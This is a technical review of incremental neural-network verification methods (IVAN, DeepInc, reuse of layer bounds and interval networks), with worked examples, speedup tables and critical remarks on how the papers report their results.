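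Plain reuse would have checked all 173 leaves of the 345-node tree. IVAN made only 14 calls, about 25 times fewer than a search that bounds all 345 nodes. The rest of the speedup must come from faster calls, which averaged about 0.12 seconds with IVAN, compared with about 0.22 seconds per node from scratch. This fits the earlier suggestion that leaves are quicker to analyze than internal nodes.

The reduction is also about as large as the pruning rule would produce if it classified nearly every split as bad. In a balanced tree with 173 leaves, each branch has seven or eight splits, and removing every second one leaves about √173, or 13, leaves. Real search trees are rarely balanced, so the match may be partly luck, but the calculation shows how much a tree can shrink even if the algorithm never removes two splits in a row.

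Most properties offer no such opportunity. Ugare and colleagues call a property easy if its old tree has at most five nodes and hard if it has more. These are the total times in seconds for three of the ten cases:

| Case | Easy properties solved | Baseline | IVAN | Hard properties solved | Baseline | IVAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN-MNIST, int16 | 86 | 19.06 | 18.06 | 12 | 160.39 | 22.81 |
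| FCN-MNIST, int8 | 86 | 20.73 | 20.14 | 12 | 174.87 | 79.84 |
| CONV-CIFAR-DEEP, int16 | 45 | 152.37 | 131.44 | 5 | 557.32 | 90.24 |

On FCN-MNIST with int16, IVAN's speedup is 7.0 for hard properties and 1.06 for easy ones. A five-node tree has only two splits, so there is little to prune, and there is nothing to prune if the analyzer proves the property at the root. IVAN also spends time storing the tree, which makes it slightly slower than the baseline on some easy properties. For this network and quantization, 83 properties had a speedup below 1.2, and IVAN verified them in 16.27 seconds total.

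A developer re-verifying one typical property should therefore expect almost no benefit from IVAN. IVAN helps when a batch includes some hard properties, since those take most of the time. The 12 hard properties on FCN-MNIST take up 89% of the baseline's time with either quantization. On the other networks, Ugare and colleagues report a geometric mean speedup of 3.1 for properties that take the baseline more than 10 seconds.

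Without the property with the 43-fold speedup, the overall speedup on FCN-MNIST with int16 would drop from about 4.4 to about 2.7. The int8 results depend less on a single property. On five of the harder properties with int8, the baseline took a total of 401 analyzer calls and 130.6 seconds, while IVAN took 118 calls and 40.26 seconds.

IVAN gives higher scores to splits that raise the lower bound, as a proof requires, but the scores don't indicate where a counterexample might be. In *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Zhang and colleagues later compared IVAN with Olive on 1,445 verification problems from 15 MNIST and CIFAR10 networks. They report that Olive performs as well as IVAN when the property holds and clearly better when there is a counterexample.

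### Two ways of averaging

The speedups in the tables above are ratios of total times, so slow properties count most. Taking the geometric mean of the speedups on each property would instead give every property the same weight. Suppose that one property takes 1 second with either verifier, and another takes 100 seconds from scratch and 10 with IVAN. The ratio of total times is 101/11, or about 9.2. The individual speedups are 1 and 10, and their geometric mean is about 3.2. The ratio of totals measures how much faster the whole batch finishes, while the geometric mean is closer to the speedup on an individual property.

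Ugare and colleagues report a geometric mean speedup of 2.4 for the MNIST and CIFAR10 classifiers in their abstract, but the ten overall speedups for full IVAN have a geometric mean of about 2.2. The 2.4 figure must come from a different calculation or a different selection of cases, and they do not say which. The difference is small, but 2.2 is safer to quote because readers can check it against the table.

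### Input splitting on collision-avoidance networks

Ugare and colleagues also tested IVAN with input splitting on the ACAS-XU networks, which have six layers of 50 neurons each. The properties tested on these networks are global and cover a wide range of flight situations, whereas local robustness covers only the neighborhood of one image. The baseline is RefineZono, a verifier that splits the input region.

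IVAN was 9.5 times faster than this baseline with int16 quantization and 3.1 times faster with int8. With int16, the baseline spent 305 seconds on the properties whose trees had more than five nodes, and IVAN spent 32.

The int16 speedup is more than twice the best result on the image classifiers. Tree size probably explains much of the difference, since larger trees leave more to prune. The baseline's trees averaged 285.4 nodes with int16, compared with about 7.5 analyzer calls per property on FCN-MNIST with int16. The time spent choosing splits may also matter. Ugare and colleagues write that the baseline uses "a strong branching strategy". In optimization, strong branching means bounding the children of several candidate splits before choosing one, which is slow. If that is the meaning here, each inherited split also saves the time needed to choose it.

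The abstract gives a geometric mean speedup of 3.8 for ACAS-XU. This cannot be the mean of the two overall speedups, which is about 5.4. Averaging over individual properties would probably give a lower figure, since easy properties would count as much as hard ones.

The paper defines the scores and the pruning rule for ReLU splits and treats input splitting as a straightforward variation. But a branch can halve the same input's range many times, while it can split each ReLU only once. The average improvement for an input therefore combines early splits of a wide range with later splits of a narrow one, and it may predict less accurately how much the next split will help. The measured speedups suggest that this does little harm on ACAS-XU.

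### Choosing α and θ

Ugare and colleagues chose α and θ with Optuna, an automatic tuning program, and measured the speedup for a grid of values on FCN-MNIST with int16. The speedup from reordering alone depended heavily on these values. It was largest with α = 0.25 and θ = 0.01, which gave the old run more weight than the original heuristic. There was no speedup with θ = 0.

The formula for H_Δ explains why. A split only adds constraints to the linear program, so a child's bound should never be lower than its parent's, and H_obs should never be negative. With θ = 0, no old split can get a penalty, so the verifier has no basis for ranking an untried ReLU above one that achieved nothing last time.

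Full IVAN is less sensitive, and even with θ = 0 it can be about 2.5 times faster than the baseline. Plain reuse has almost the same speedup, 2.51, on the same network and quantization. This makes sense because, according to the pseudocode, IVAN prunes only splits with an improvement below θ. At θ = 0 there are none, so the search starts from the complete old tree. On this network, a well-chosen positive θ therefore accounts for most of the increase in speedup from about 2.5 to 4.43.

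A θ that works well for one network may work poorly for another, because the improvements are differences between bounds on the network's output and so depend on the scale of that output. If we multiply the weights of the last layer by 10, every improvement becomes ten times larger without changing any predicted class. A θ of 0.01 would then remove fewer splits.

The paper mentions no separate set of properties for tuning. The grid of values comes from FCN-MNIST with int16, which also has the highest speedup in the results table. If Ugare and colleagues tuned α and θ on the same properties they report, the speedups are probably somewhat optimistic. A θ that happens to suit the one 345-node tree would raise the total on its own, even though two parameters cannot fit a hundred properties closely. A developer who tunes the parameters on one set of properties and then verifies another may see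 smaller gains.

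## Rechecking old infeasibility proofs in an SMT solver

IVAN carries the old splits over to the updated network, but its analyzer must prove every leaf again from scratch. DeepInc tries to reuse part of each leaf's proof as well. Yang and colleagues built DeepInc on Marabou, an SMT-based verifier and optimized version of Reluplex, the procedure Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017.

These verifiers search for a counterexample to the property. They combine the input region, the network's equations and the negation of the property into one set of constraints, and look for values that satisfy all of them. The result is SAT if such values exist, which means the property is false, and UNSAT if none exist, which means it holds.

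### How Reluplex searches for a counterexample

Reluplex extends simplex, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It gives every variable a trial value and repairs the violated constraints one at a time. Yang and colleagues illustrate it on a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs:

- x₃ = 0.2x₁ − 0.7x₂ − 0.1
- x₄ = 0.8x₁ − 0.8x₂
- x₅ = ReLU(x₃) and x₆ = ReLU(x₄)
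- y = 0.4x₅ + 0.6x₆

The property is y < 0.3, so the solver looks for an input with y ≥ 0.3.

Simplex handles only linear constraints, so the solver starts with weaker facts about each ReLU, for example that its output is never below its input. For the first ReLU, with input x₃ and output x₅, it adds a variable x₇ = x₅ − x₃ and requires x₇ ≥ 0. It adds a similar variable, x₈, for the second ReLU.

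The tableau is the list of linear equations, arranged so that each has one variable alone on the left. The variables on the left are called basic, and the rest are nonbasic. The solver can change a nonbasic variable freely, and the equations then determine the basic variables. To change a basic variable, the solver first has to pivot, which means solving that variable's equation for one of the nonbasic variables on the right and substituting the result into the other equations. This swaps the roles of the two variables.

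In the example, the search starts at x₁ = x₂ = −1, which gives x₃ = 0.4 and x₄ = 0. These four values stay the same through the first two pivots:

| Stage | x₅ | x₆ | x₇ | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | x₇ is below 0, y is below 0.3 |
| after swapping x₇ and x₅ | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | y is below 0.3 |
| after swapping y and x₆ | 0.4 | 0.233 | 0 | 0.3 | x₆ should be ReLU(0) = 0 |

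The last row satisfies every linear constraint but breaks a ReLU. If the solver repairs it by swapping x₆ and y back, it returns to the row above and could loop. After a set number of steps, Reluplex stops making local repairs and splits on a ReLU. Here it splits on x₄, because x₄'s ReLU has caused a conflict and x₃'s has not. It then repeats the process in each branch, so the whole run is a depth-first branch-and-bound search.

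### How one equation rules out a branch

The solver closes a branch when a single equation in the tableau contradicts the bounds on its variables. To check an equation, it computes the largest value the right side can take, using the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative one. If that value is below the left variable's lower bound, no assignment can satisfy the equation. The same is true if the smallest value of the right side is above the left variable's upper bound.

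Whether a contradiction shows up depends on which variables are basic. Take the branch with x₄ ≤ 0 and x₃ ≥ 0. The second ReLU outputs zero there and the first passes its input through, so x₆ = 0 and x₇ = 0. After the first pivot, the equation for y is

y = 0.08x₁ − 0.28x₂ + 0.6x₆ + 0.4x₇ − 0.04

With x₁ at most 1 and x₂ at least −1, the right side can reach 0.32. The search needs y ≥ 0.3, so there is no contradiction yet. Suppose the solver now swaps x₁ with x₄. The equation becomes

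y = −0.2x₂ + 0.1x₄ + 0.6x₆ + 0.4x₇ − 0.04

Since x₄ can't be positive, the right side is now at most 0.16, so the branch is impossible. Both equations are true of the same network, but only the second uses the assumption about x₄.

By Farkas' lemma, if no values satisfy a set of linear equations and bounds, then some weighted sum of the equations contradicts the bounds by itself. *PICID* (2025) includes a small example with four equations, in which the weights 1, −1, −1 and 1 prove one leaf UNSAT. According to *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, an extended version of Marabou stores the weights used to derive each variable's current bounds and updates them whenever the tableau changes, so it can write out a certificate as soon as it proves a leaf UNSAT.

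Each equation in the tableau is a weighted sum of the original equations, and the choice of basic variables determines the weights. Instead of these weights, DeepInc stores the set of basic variables and the name of the variable on the left of the equation. This is enough to rebuild the equation later, even for a different network.

### What the stored tree contains

DeepInc takes as input the search tree from Marabou's run on the original network. The tree for the example has four leaves:

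| Signs on the branch | Label | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| x₄ ≤ 0, x₃ ≤ 0 | UNSAT | no counterexample |
| x₄ ≤ 0, x₃ ≥ 0 | UNSAT | no counterexample |
| x₄ ≥ 0, x₃ ≤ 0 | SAT | counterexample at (0.675, 0.05) |
| x₄ ≥ 0, x₃ ≥ 0 | none | the solver stopped before visiting it |

An UNSAT run has only UNSAT leaves, while a SAT run has exactly one SAT leaf and possibly some unvisited ones. For each visited leaf, the tree also stores the tableau, basic variables, bounds and trial values from the solver's last state before it reached a verdict. From the tree, DeepInc uses only the ReLU signs on the branch, the set of basic variables and, for an UNSAT leaf, the position of the equation that produced the contradiction.

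### Before the leaves

DeepInc first analyzes the updated network with DeepPoly, which quickly bounds each neuron by linear functions of the neurons before it. If these bounds prove the property, DeepInc returns UNSAT without using the old tree. Plain reuse lacks this check, so it can waste many calls on a network that has become easy to verify, as the earlier toy example showed.

Next, DeepInc removes every branch that the new bounds rule out, along with everything below it. This saves the time that plain reuse would spend on leaves that contain no inputs.

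### Checking an old UNSAT leaf

For an old UNSAT leaf, DeepInc tries to repeat the old proof with the new weights. The procedure has six steps.

1. Impose the ReLU signs on the branch and run DeepPoly under these assumptions.
2. Build a linear program from the input region, the opposite of the property, the signs and the new weights, with Ehlers's triangle for each ambiguous ReLU. If it has no solution, close the leaf.
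3. Otherwise, minimize and maximize each variable in the old contradictory equation over the same linear program, to get tighter bounds.
4. Rewrite the new network's tableau so that it has the same basic variables as the old one. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, does this directly, without repeating the old pivots.
5. Check whether the rebuilt equation contradicts the tightened bounds. If it does, close the leaf.
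6. If it does not, resume the Reluplex search from this state, with further splits if necessary.

Suppose an update changes the first equation of the example network to x₃ = 0.21x₁ − 0.72x₂ − 0.1. At the leaf with x₄ ≤ 0 and x₃ ≥ 0, the old basic variables now give

y = −0.204x₂ + 0.105x₄ + 0.6x₆ + 0.4x₇ − 0.04

The coefficients have changed slightly, and the right side is now at most 0.164 instead of 0.16. This is still well below 0.3, so the old argument also works for the new network.

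Step 3 is needed because DeepPoly's bounds are often too loose. DeepPoly works forward through the network, so an assumption about one neuron cannot narrow the range of another neuron in the same layer or an earlier one. At this leaf, it does not use what x₄ ≤ 0 implies about the inputs and allows x₃ to reach 0.83, so its bound on y is 0.332. A linear program applies all the constraints together, which limits x₃ to at most 0.41.

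Tightening takes two linear programs per variable, and in a network with hundreds of ReLUs the old equation may contain hundreds of variables. To reduce this computation, Yang and colleagues tighten only the bounds on the network's inputs in their experiments, then run DeepPoly again from the smaller input box. A network with five inputs needs ten linear programs per leaf. The resulting bounds can be looser than if DeepInc tightened each variable in the equation directly, but every neuron gets new bounds, which also helps the search in step 6. The method suits networks with few inputs. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, it would need 1,568 linear programs per leaf.

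A solver could also apply the stored weights from the old sum to the new network's equations and check the result against fresh bounds, since any weighted sum of true equations is true. In the example this gives y = 0.004x₁ − 0.208x₂ + 0.1x₄ + 0.6x₆ + 0.4x₇ − 0.04. The x₁ terms used to cancel exactly but now leave a small remainder, which raises the limit to 0.172, still a contradiction. In a large network, such remainders could add up to more than the old proof's margin. Rebuilding the equation from its basic variables removes them.

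### The lazy variant

While testing DeepInc, Yang and colleagues found that restoring the old basic variables usually did not help, because the solver could still close most leaves immediately with a different set. So they added a "lazy" variant that skips step 4, tightens the bounds with the cheaper method, and continues from the solver's current tableau. This variant was usually faster.

They present this as an observation and do not explain it, but the procedure suggests a reason. Step 2 checks whether any point satisfies all the linear constraints at the leaf. If one does, it lies within the tightened bounds of step 3, which come from the same linear program, and it satisfies every equation in the tableau, which only restates the same constraints. No equation can then contradict its variables' bounds. In exact arithmetic, step 5 can therefore never close a leaf that step 2 has left open,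 whichever variables are basic.

This argument does not apply to the tightening method that takes less compute. Once the input box is smaller, DeepPoly computes narrower ranges for the ReLUs, which shrinks their triangles. This can produce a contradiction that was absent from the first linear program. But the contradiction comes from the new bounds, and the solver can find it without the old basic variables.

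The old basic variables might still save some pivots when the search resumes in step 6, because the solver would start closer to where the old run ended. But the lazy variant was usually faster, so rebuilding the tableau probably took longer than the saved pivots would have.

So the state that produced each contradiction, the most detailed information in the stored tree, seems to matter least. The splits and the label on each leaf remain useful. Without step 4, DeepInc treats an UNSAT leaf much as plain reuse does. It differs mainly in its analyzer, which solves several linear programs per leaf to narrow the input box, and in the Reluplex search that follows.

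In the experiments, Yang and colleagues switched on only two of their four optimizations, the cheaper tightening method and the lazy variant. The measured version of DeepInc therefore proves the old leaves again under the same splits, rather than replaying the old proofs as the main algorithm describes.

### When the old run found a counterexample

If the old result was SAT, DeepInc starts with the SAT leaf, because a counterexample with the same ReLU signs probably still exists after a small update. If that leaf has none, DeepInc tries the unvisited leaves and then the old UNSAT leaves. Yang and colleagues reason that an unvisited leaf is more likely to contain a counterexample than one that the old run proved to have none.

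The SAT leaf and the unvisited leaves have no old contradiction to check, so DeepInc runs Reluplex on each one under the signs on its branch. Only the UNSAT leaves go through the six steps above.

Among the unvisited leaves, DeepInc starts with those closest to the SAT leaf. The distance between two leaves is the number of sign assumptions that appear on one branch but not the other. In the example, the SAT leaf assumes x₄ ≥ 0 and x₃ ≤ 0, and the unvisited leaf assumes x₄ ≥ 0 and x₃ ≥ 0. Each assumption about x₃ appears on only one of the two branches, so the distance is 2. One of the UNSAT leaves is also at distance 2, since it differs from the SAT leaf only in the sign of x₄, but DeepInc visits it after the unvisited leaf because it is labelled UNSAT.

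If the old search was strictly depth-first, this rule visits the remaining leaves in the order that search would have followed anyway. When such a search stops at a counterexample, the only unvisited leaves are the untried sides of the splits above it. If the SAT leaf lies below d splits, the untried side of the kth split from the top is at distance d − k + 2, so the untried side of the lowest split is the nearest. The distance measure can make a difference only if the old run explored several branches at once and left unvisited leaves elsewhere in the tree.

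Yang and colleagues trace the procedure on two modified versions of the example network. In the first, which is close to the original, DeepInc starts with the SAT leaf and finds a counterexample at (0.714, 0.204) after one pivot, so it doesn't check the other three leaves. In the second, which differs much more, the SAT leaf no longer contains a counterexample, and neither does the unvisited leaf. DeepInc then checks the two UNSAT leaves, closes both immediately with tightened bounds, and returns UNSAT, which means the update has removed the violation.

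DeepInc does not run the updated network on the old counterexample, although this would take almost no time. In the earlier update, where x₃ became 0.21x₁ − 0.72x₂ − 0.1, the old counterexample (0.675, 0.05) gives y ≈ 0.302 and still violates the property. However, it now makes x₃ slightly positive, which puts it in the unvisited leaf instead of the SAT leaf. DeepInc would still find a counterexample, because the SAT leaf contains others, such as (0.7, 0.07).

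An old counterexample does not always remain valid after a weight update, because simplex tends to move a variable only as far as its bound. The original counterexample had y = 0.3 exactly, so a small change in the other direction would have made it invalid. Another of the four optimizations addresses this with a gradient-based attack, which follows the network's slope toward a violation. Before Reluplex starts, the attack looks for counterexamples with the SAT leaf's ReLU signs. The experiments did not use this optimization.

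### Why the answer is correct

Yang and colleagues prove that DeepInc returns UNSAT if and only if the property holds. Their proof uses the same covering argument as plain reuse, which still applies because DeepInc removes a branch only if no input can reach it. At each remaining leaf, DeepInc ends with a valid contradiction, a counterexample or a full Reluplex search, and Reluplex is sound and complete. The order in which DeepInc visits branches affects the running time but not the verdict.

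The theorem is about the algorithm, but a program that rounds its numbers can make small errors. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* reports how this affects Marabou. Its checker could not derive a contradiction from the recorded weights at 77 leaves in Marabou's certificates, although Marabou's overall UNSAT answers were still right. DeepInc inherits the same arithmetic, so its results also need an independent check to count as certificates.

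### Results on collision-avoidance networks

Yang and colleagues compared DeepInc with Marabou on five networks chosen at random from the 45 in the ACAS-XU family. Each has five inputs. They checked four standard safety properties and three local robustness properties. They updated the networks by randomly changing all or some of the weights by up to 5%. Both solvers ran on an eight-core laptop, using at most 16 parallel processes, with a limit of 20,000 seconds (about five and a half hours) per query. DeepInc also received the tree from Marabou's run on the original network.

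| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Cases in which DeepInc was faster | 81% |
| Marabou's total time divided by DeepInc's | 2.003 |
| Reported acceleration on UNSAT cases | 61% |
| Reported acceleration on SAT cases | 4101% |
| Timeouts | one for each solver, on the same case |

The paper does not define "acceleration", but it describes the overall ratio of 2.003 as an acceleration of 100%. An acceleration of 61% should therefore mean a speedup of about 1.6x, and 4101% a speedup of about 42x.

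If both accelerations are ratios of total times, as the overall figure is, SAT cases took about a fifth of Marabou's time and about 1% of DeepInc's. DeepInc almost eliminated the time spent finding counterexamples again, but it saved much less on proving properties that hold, which took most of the time. A developer whose properties mostly hold should expect a speedup closer to 1.6 than to 2.

The benefit also varied across properties. When the update changed all the weights, DeepInc was more than 100 times faster in 11 cases, all on the four safety properties. On local robustness, the two solvers performed about equally well.

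DeepInc was only 1.6 times faster on UNSAT cases, even though it closed about 86% to 89% of the old UNSAT leaves without further search. If every leaf took equally long and the check took no time, closing 86% of them would make verification about seven times faster. So either the linear programs take up much of the time or the few leaves that stay open are much harder than the rest. The second explanation seems likely, since a leaf that the new linear program cannot close may need a whole subtree of new splits.

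Some of DeepInc's gain over Marabou may come from analyzing each leaf with a stronger relaxation rather than from reusing the old run. DeepInc's linear programs include the upper edge of Ehlers's triangle, which Marabou's standard tableau omits. One of the two optimizations that Yang and colleagues left out would have added it. Marabou might have been faster with the same relaxation and no stored tree, but the experiments do not separate the two effects.

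### Where the counterexamples were

The location of the counterexample largely determines whether DeepInc is fast on a SAT case. When DeepInc beat Marabou, more than 90% of the counterexamples on the updated network were in the same branch as the old SAT leaf; when it was slower, none were. DeepInc always starts at the old SAT leaf, so when the counterexample is elsewhere, it has to finish searching that leaf, and possibly many others, before it reaches the right one, which can take a long time.

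Yang and colleagues looked for a similar explanation for the slow UNSAT cases and found a weaker one. They divided the cases into five groups by type of update and compared how many old UNSAT leaves DeepInc closed without further search. In four groups, the share in the slow cases was at most about five percentage points below the group average. In the fifth, it was 66%, compared with an average of 89%. Most of the old proofs therefore still succeed in slow cases, although Yang and colleagues conclude that they "mostly fail". The slowdown must come mainly from how long the remaining leaves take, which they do not report.

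### Two accounts of the largest gains

The abstract and results section of the 2023 paper disagree about where DeepInc helps most. In the abstract, Yang and colleagues report the largest accelerations, by several orders of magnitude, in cases where the property holds before and after the update. In the results section, the largest accelerations are on SAT cases, where the property is false. The abstract is most likely mistaken, because it also cites its figure as evidence that DeepInc is good at finding counterexamples, and a property that holds has none. The results section is therefore the more reliable source.

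The published version supports this reading. It appeared in Chinese in the *Journal of Software* in August 2025, with one additional author and a different first author. *Incremental Verification for Neural Network* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) reports in its abstract that DeepInc is faster than Marabou in most cases. It also reports a significant speedup over α,β-CROWN, a much stronger verifier than Marabou, on networks that violate the property both before and after the update.

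### No update changed a verdict

In the 2023 experiments, every updated network had the same verdict as the original on every property. This is the most favorable situation for DeepInc, which is based on the assumption that each leaf will probably have the same result as last time.

The experiments therefore do not show how DeepInc performs when an update breaks a property that used to hold, which is the main reason to verify a network again. The old tree then has only UNSAT leaves, so DeepInc has no SAT leaf to start from, and its algorithm gives no order for visiting the UNSAT ones. It would have to check all the leaves that happen to come before the one containing the new counterexample, then search that leaf with ordinary Reluplex. Olive does give an order for this case.

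No update repaired a violation either. The second modified network in the two-ReLU example shows that the algorithm can handle this case, but DeepInc has to search the SAT leaf and every unvisited leaf without an old proof to reuse. Yang and colleagues also use DeepInc to check repaired networks, where the developer hopes for exactly this change.

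## Why neuron bounds and learned conflicts do not carry over directly

Besides building a tree of splits, the verifier computes a range for every neuron and finds combinations of ReLU signs that cannot occur. Computing these results takes most of the running time, so reusing them could save more time than reusing the splits. But they were derived from the old weights, and an update can make them false.

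### Advice and facts

The results of an old run are either advice or facts. Advice, such as which ReLU to split next, guides the search. A fact is a claim about the network's values, such as "this neuron's input is never above 4".

| Stored result | Kind | After a weight update |
|---|---|---|
| splits | advice | safe to use |
| scores of the splits | advice | safe to use |
| order in which to visit the leaves | advice | safe to use |
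| range of a neuron's values | fact | may be false |
| lower bound at a node | fact | may be false |
| conflict | fact | may be false |

Reusing a search tree that suits the new weights poorly only wastes time, because the verifier still checks every leaf with those weights. Reusing neuron bounds or learned conflicts is more dangerous, because the verifier uses them to skip work. If one no longer holds after the update, the verifier can skip inputs that violate the property and wrongly report that the property holds.

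An old bound can guide the choice of splits or help prove that a leaf can be closed. IVAN uses the old lower bounds to score splits but never to close a leaf. Both IVAN and DeepInc compute new bounds before closing a leaf.

### How far a neuron can move

Old bounds still contain some information after an update, because a small change in the weights can move each neuron only so far. Suppose neuron i computes zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ, where the xⱼ are the outputs of the previous layer, and let primes mark the updated network. For the same network input, the two values of the neuron differ by

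z′ᵢ − zᵢ = Σⱼ W′ᵢⱼ(x′ⱼ − xⱼ) + Σⱼ (W′ᵢⱼ − Wᵢⱼ)xⱼ + (b′ᵢ − bᵢ)

The first sum comes from changes in earlier layers, and the rest comes from changes to this neuron's own weights and bias. Let eⱼ be a limit on how far xⱼ can move, and let mⱼ be a limit on the size of xⱼ in the original network. The neuron then moves by at most

eᵢ = Σⱼ (|W′ᵢⱼ| eⱼ + |ΔWᵢⱼ| mⱼ) + |Δbᵢ|

where Δ stands for the change in a weight or bias. A ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so eᵢ also limits how far the neuron's output moves. Both networks receive the same input, so e is zero there, and we can compute the other limits one layer at a time. If the old range was [l, u], the new values lie in [l − eᵢ, u + eᵢ].

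The toy network from earlier sections has inputs between −2 and 2, a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and y = −a − b. Suppose an update changes a to ReLU(0.99x₁ + 1.02x₂) and y to −1.01a − b.

- **Layer 1.** The weights of a change by 0.01 and 0.02, and each input is at most 2 in size, so e = 0.01 × 2 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.06 for a. For b it is 0. The old range of a's input, −4 to 4, becomes −4.06 to 4.06. The exact new range is −4.02 to 4.02.
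- **Layer 2.** The old value of a was at most 4, so e = 1.01 × 0.06 + 0.01 × 4 ≈ 0.101 for y. The largest change that actually occurs is about 0.061.

The old tree had a lower bound of −4 at every leaf, so y ≥ −4 held on the whole region. The updated output is therefore at least about −4.101, which is above the required −5. This proves the property on the updated network without calling the analyzer.

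The method rarely works this well in larger networks, because the limits grow with depth. A neuron with 100 incoming weights of size 0.1 can multiply the previous layer's shift by 10. After three such layers, a shift of 0.001 can grow to 1, even before counting the changes to the later layers' own weights. The proof also needs a margin to absorb the shift, but the smallest margin in a large tree is often tiny, because a verifier stops working on a leaf as soon as the leaf's bound reaches zero.

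Widening makes sense only for bounds that took a lot of computation, for instance two linear programs per neuron. It gains little for bounds that are quick to compute, because computing all the eᵢ takes about as much work as running interval arithmetic on the updated network, which would give 4.02 in the example instead of 4.06.

### Why widening fails under a ReLU split

The derivation compares the two networks on the same input. A bound computed under a split covers only the inputs on one side of that split, and a weight update can move an input to the other side.

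Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and output y = |x + 0.3| + 0.05, where two ReLUs produce the absolute value. A third ReLU has input c = 0.1x and no effect on y. The property is y ≥ 0, and the old tree has one split, on c. (A good analyzer would not need this split, but in a larger network the same situation could occur below a split that the analyzer did need.) The update raises c to 0.1x + 0.05 and lowers y by 0.1, so e is 0.1 for the output.

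| Leaf | Old bound on y | Old bound minus 0.1 | Actual minimum after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| c ≥ 0 | 0.35 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| c < 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.15 |

Suppose a verifier closes the leaf c ≥ 0 because its widened bound is positive and runs the analyzer only on the leaf c < 0. There y is now at least 0.15, so the analyzer proves the leaf and the verifier reports that the property holds. But at x = −0.3 the updated network outputs −0.05. The update changed c at that input from −0.03 to 0.02, which moved the input from the leaf c < 0 to the leaf c ≥ 0, whose stored bound never covered it.

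The verifier therefore has to recompute bounds that depend on a ReLU split. There are three exceptions:

- If the widened output bounds are nonnegative at every leaf, the property holds. Every input was in some leaf of the old tree, so the smallest old leaf bound is valid for the whole region.
- With input splitting, a leaf contains the same inputs before and after the update, so widening is valid leaf by leaf.
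- If only the last layer changes, no hidden neuron changes its value or its sign. Any hidden-layer bound that the verifier derived from the input region and the splits is still true.

### Checking old layer bounds against new weights

*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) avoids the problem with splits by storing bounds for the whole input region. The method assumes the old proof produced a set Sᵢ for each layer i, such as a box with a lower and an upper bound for every neuron. In that proof, the first layer maps the input region into S₁, each later layer maps one set into the next, and the last set contains only safe outputs.

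After an update, the verifier checks the same chain with the new weights:

1. The new first layer maps every input in the region into S₁.
2. Each new middle layer maps all of Sᵢ into Sᵢ₊₁.
3. The new last layer maps all of Sₙ₋₁ to safe outputs.

If all the checks succeed, the property holds for the updated network. The method uses the old sets only as guesses and proves them again. Each check involves only one layer and does not depend on the others, so the verifier can run them all in parallel.

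The sets need some slack, or the layer-by-layer proof fails as soon as one neuron exceeds its old range. Cheng and Yan therefore also allow a check to cover several layers. In a six-layer network, the verifier might keep only S₂ and S₄ and check three pairs of layers. Each check is harder, but an exact method can use the slack in the old bounds.

A small network from their paper shows where this slack comes from. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and it computes

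- n₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂)
- n₂ = ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂)
- n₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- n₄ = ReLU(2n₁ + 2n₂ − n₃)

Interval arithmetic gives n₄ a range of 0 to 12, because n₁ and n₂ can each reach 3. But they cannot both reach 3 at the same input, and the true maximum of n₄ is 6. Now suppose that an update raises the weight on n₂ from 2 to 2.1. Interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 12.3, which is outside the stored range. An exact check of both layers gives 6.3, which is well inside it, so the rest of the old chain can stay as it is. (Cheng and Yan use this network to illustrate a larger input region instead of new weights.)

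If one check fails, the verifier can replace the failing set with a larger one and propagate it forward until it fits inside an old set again. If it never fits, the verifier has to determine whether the updated network can reach the added values. In the worst case, the first layer's check fails and the verifier starts over. A check can fail even when the property holds, because the old sets may be too tight or too loose for the new weights.

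Cheng and Yan also describe reusing a network abstraction, a simpler network whose possible outputs include all those of the original. If the updated network has the same abstraction, the old proof applies to it too.

They tested the layer-based method on a one-tenth-scale model car that steers by camera. Its network takes a 224 × 224 pixel image and outputs the position of the next point to drive toward. They verified only the layers after the convolutions because verification tools could not handle the whole network. They then fine-tuned these layers four times, each time starting from the previous version.

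| Update | Time to re-verify, as a share of the original time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37.52% |
| 2 | 4.19% |
| 3 | 4.68% |
| 4 | 8.52% |

The property held in every case. Cheng and Yan say the first result was weaker because the original verification was already fast. Their best figure, 0.16%, comes from a different test, in which the input region grew and the weights stayed the same.

The times in the table are somewhat lower than they would be on a single processor. The checks ran on two parts of the network, and each figure counts only the slowest check, as if all of them ran at once. If there was one check per part, running them one after the other would at most double the figures, to between about 8% and 75%. The figures also compare the new run with the original run, not with a fresh run on the updated network, so they are not speedups in the sense used for IVAN and DeepInc.

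### Leaving room for future updates

Some networks keep learning after deployment, and their developers would have to verify them again after every training step. For such networks, Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, prove a result in advance for a range of weights. They replace each weight with an interval (−2 might become the range from −2.1 to −1.9) and call the result an interval neural network. Interval arithmetic works as usual, except that the weights are now ranges too.

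If the interval network has the property, so does every network whose weights lie inside the intervals. After an update, the verifier only has to check that each new weight is still within its interval. When a weight leaves its interval, the verifier builds a new interval network around the current weights. Building one can take a while, so Wei and Liu propose building the next in the background while the current one is still valid.

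Wider intervals stay valid for more updates but give looser bounds, so fewer subproblems pass verification. Wei and Liu recommend an interval of five times the largest change in a single update. If the interval extends that far on each side of the weight, one interval network covers at least five updates.

They combine this with two other techniques. The verifier keeps the old leaves, which they call branches, and builds new ones only if the old ones no longer prove enough of the input region. If only the last layer changes, the verifier also keeps the stored bounds of the layer before it. Both techniques are safe because the verifier splits the input region rather than the ReLUs, so every branch contains the same inputs after each update.

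Their main test used a network that predicts a person's next three velocities from the last three. It has four layers with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, and they verified it after each of 100 training steps, using 250 branches. They also tested an image classifier. These are the average times in seconds:

| Network and update | From scratch | Old branches | Old branches and interval network |
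|---|---|---|---|
| motion prediction, all layers | 11.55 | 3.90 | 0.43 |
| motion prediction, last layer only | 11.40 | 3.94 | 0.38 |
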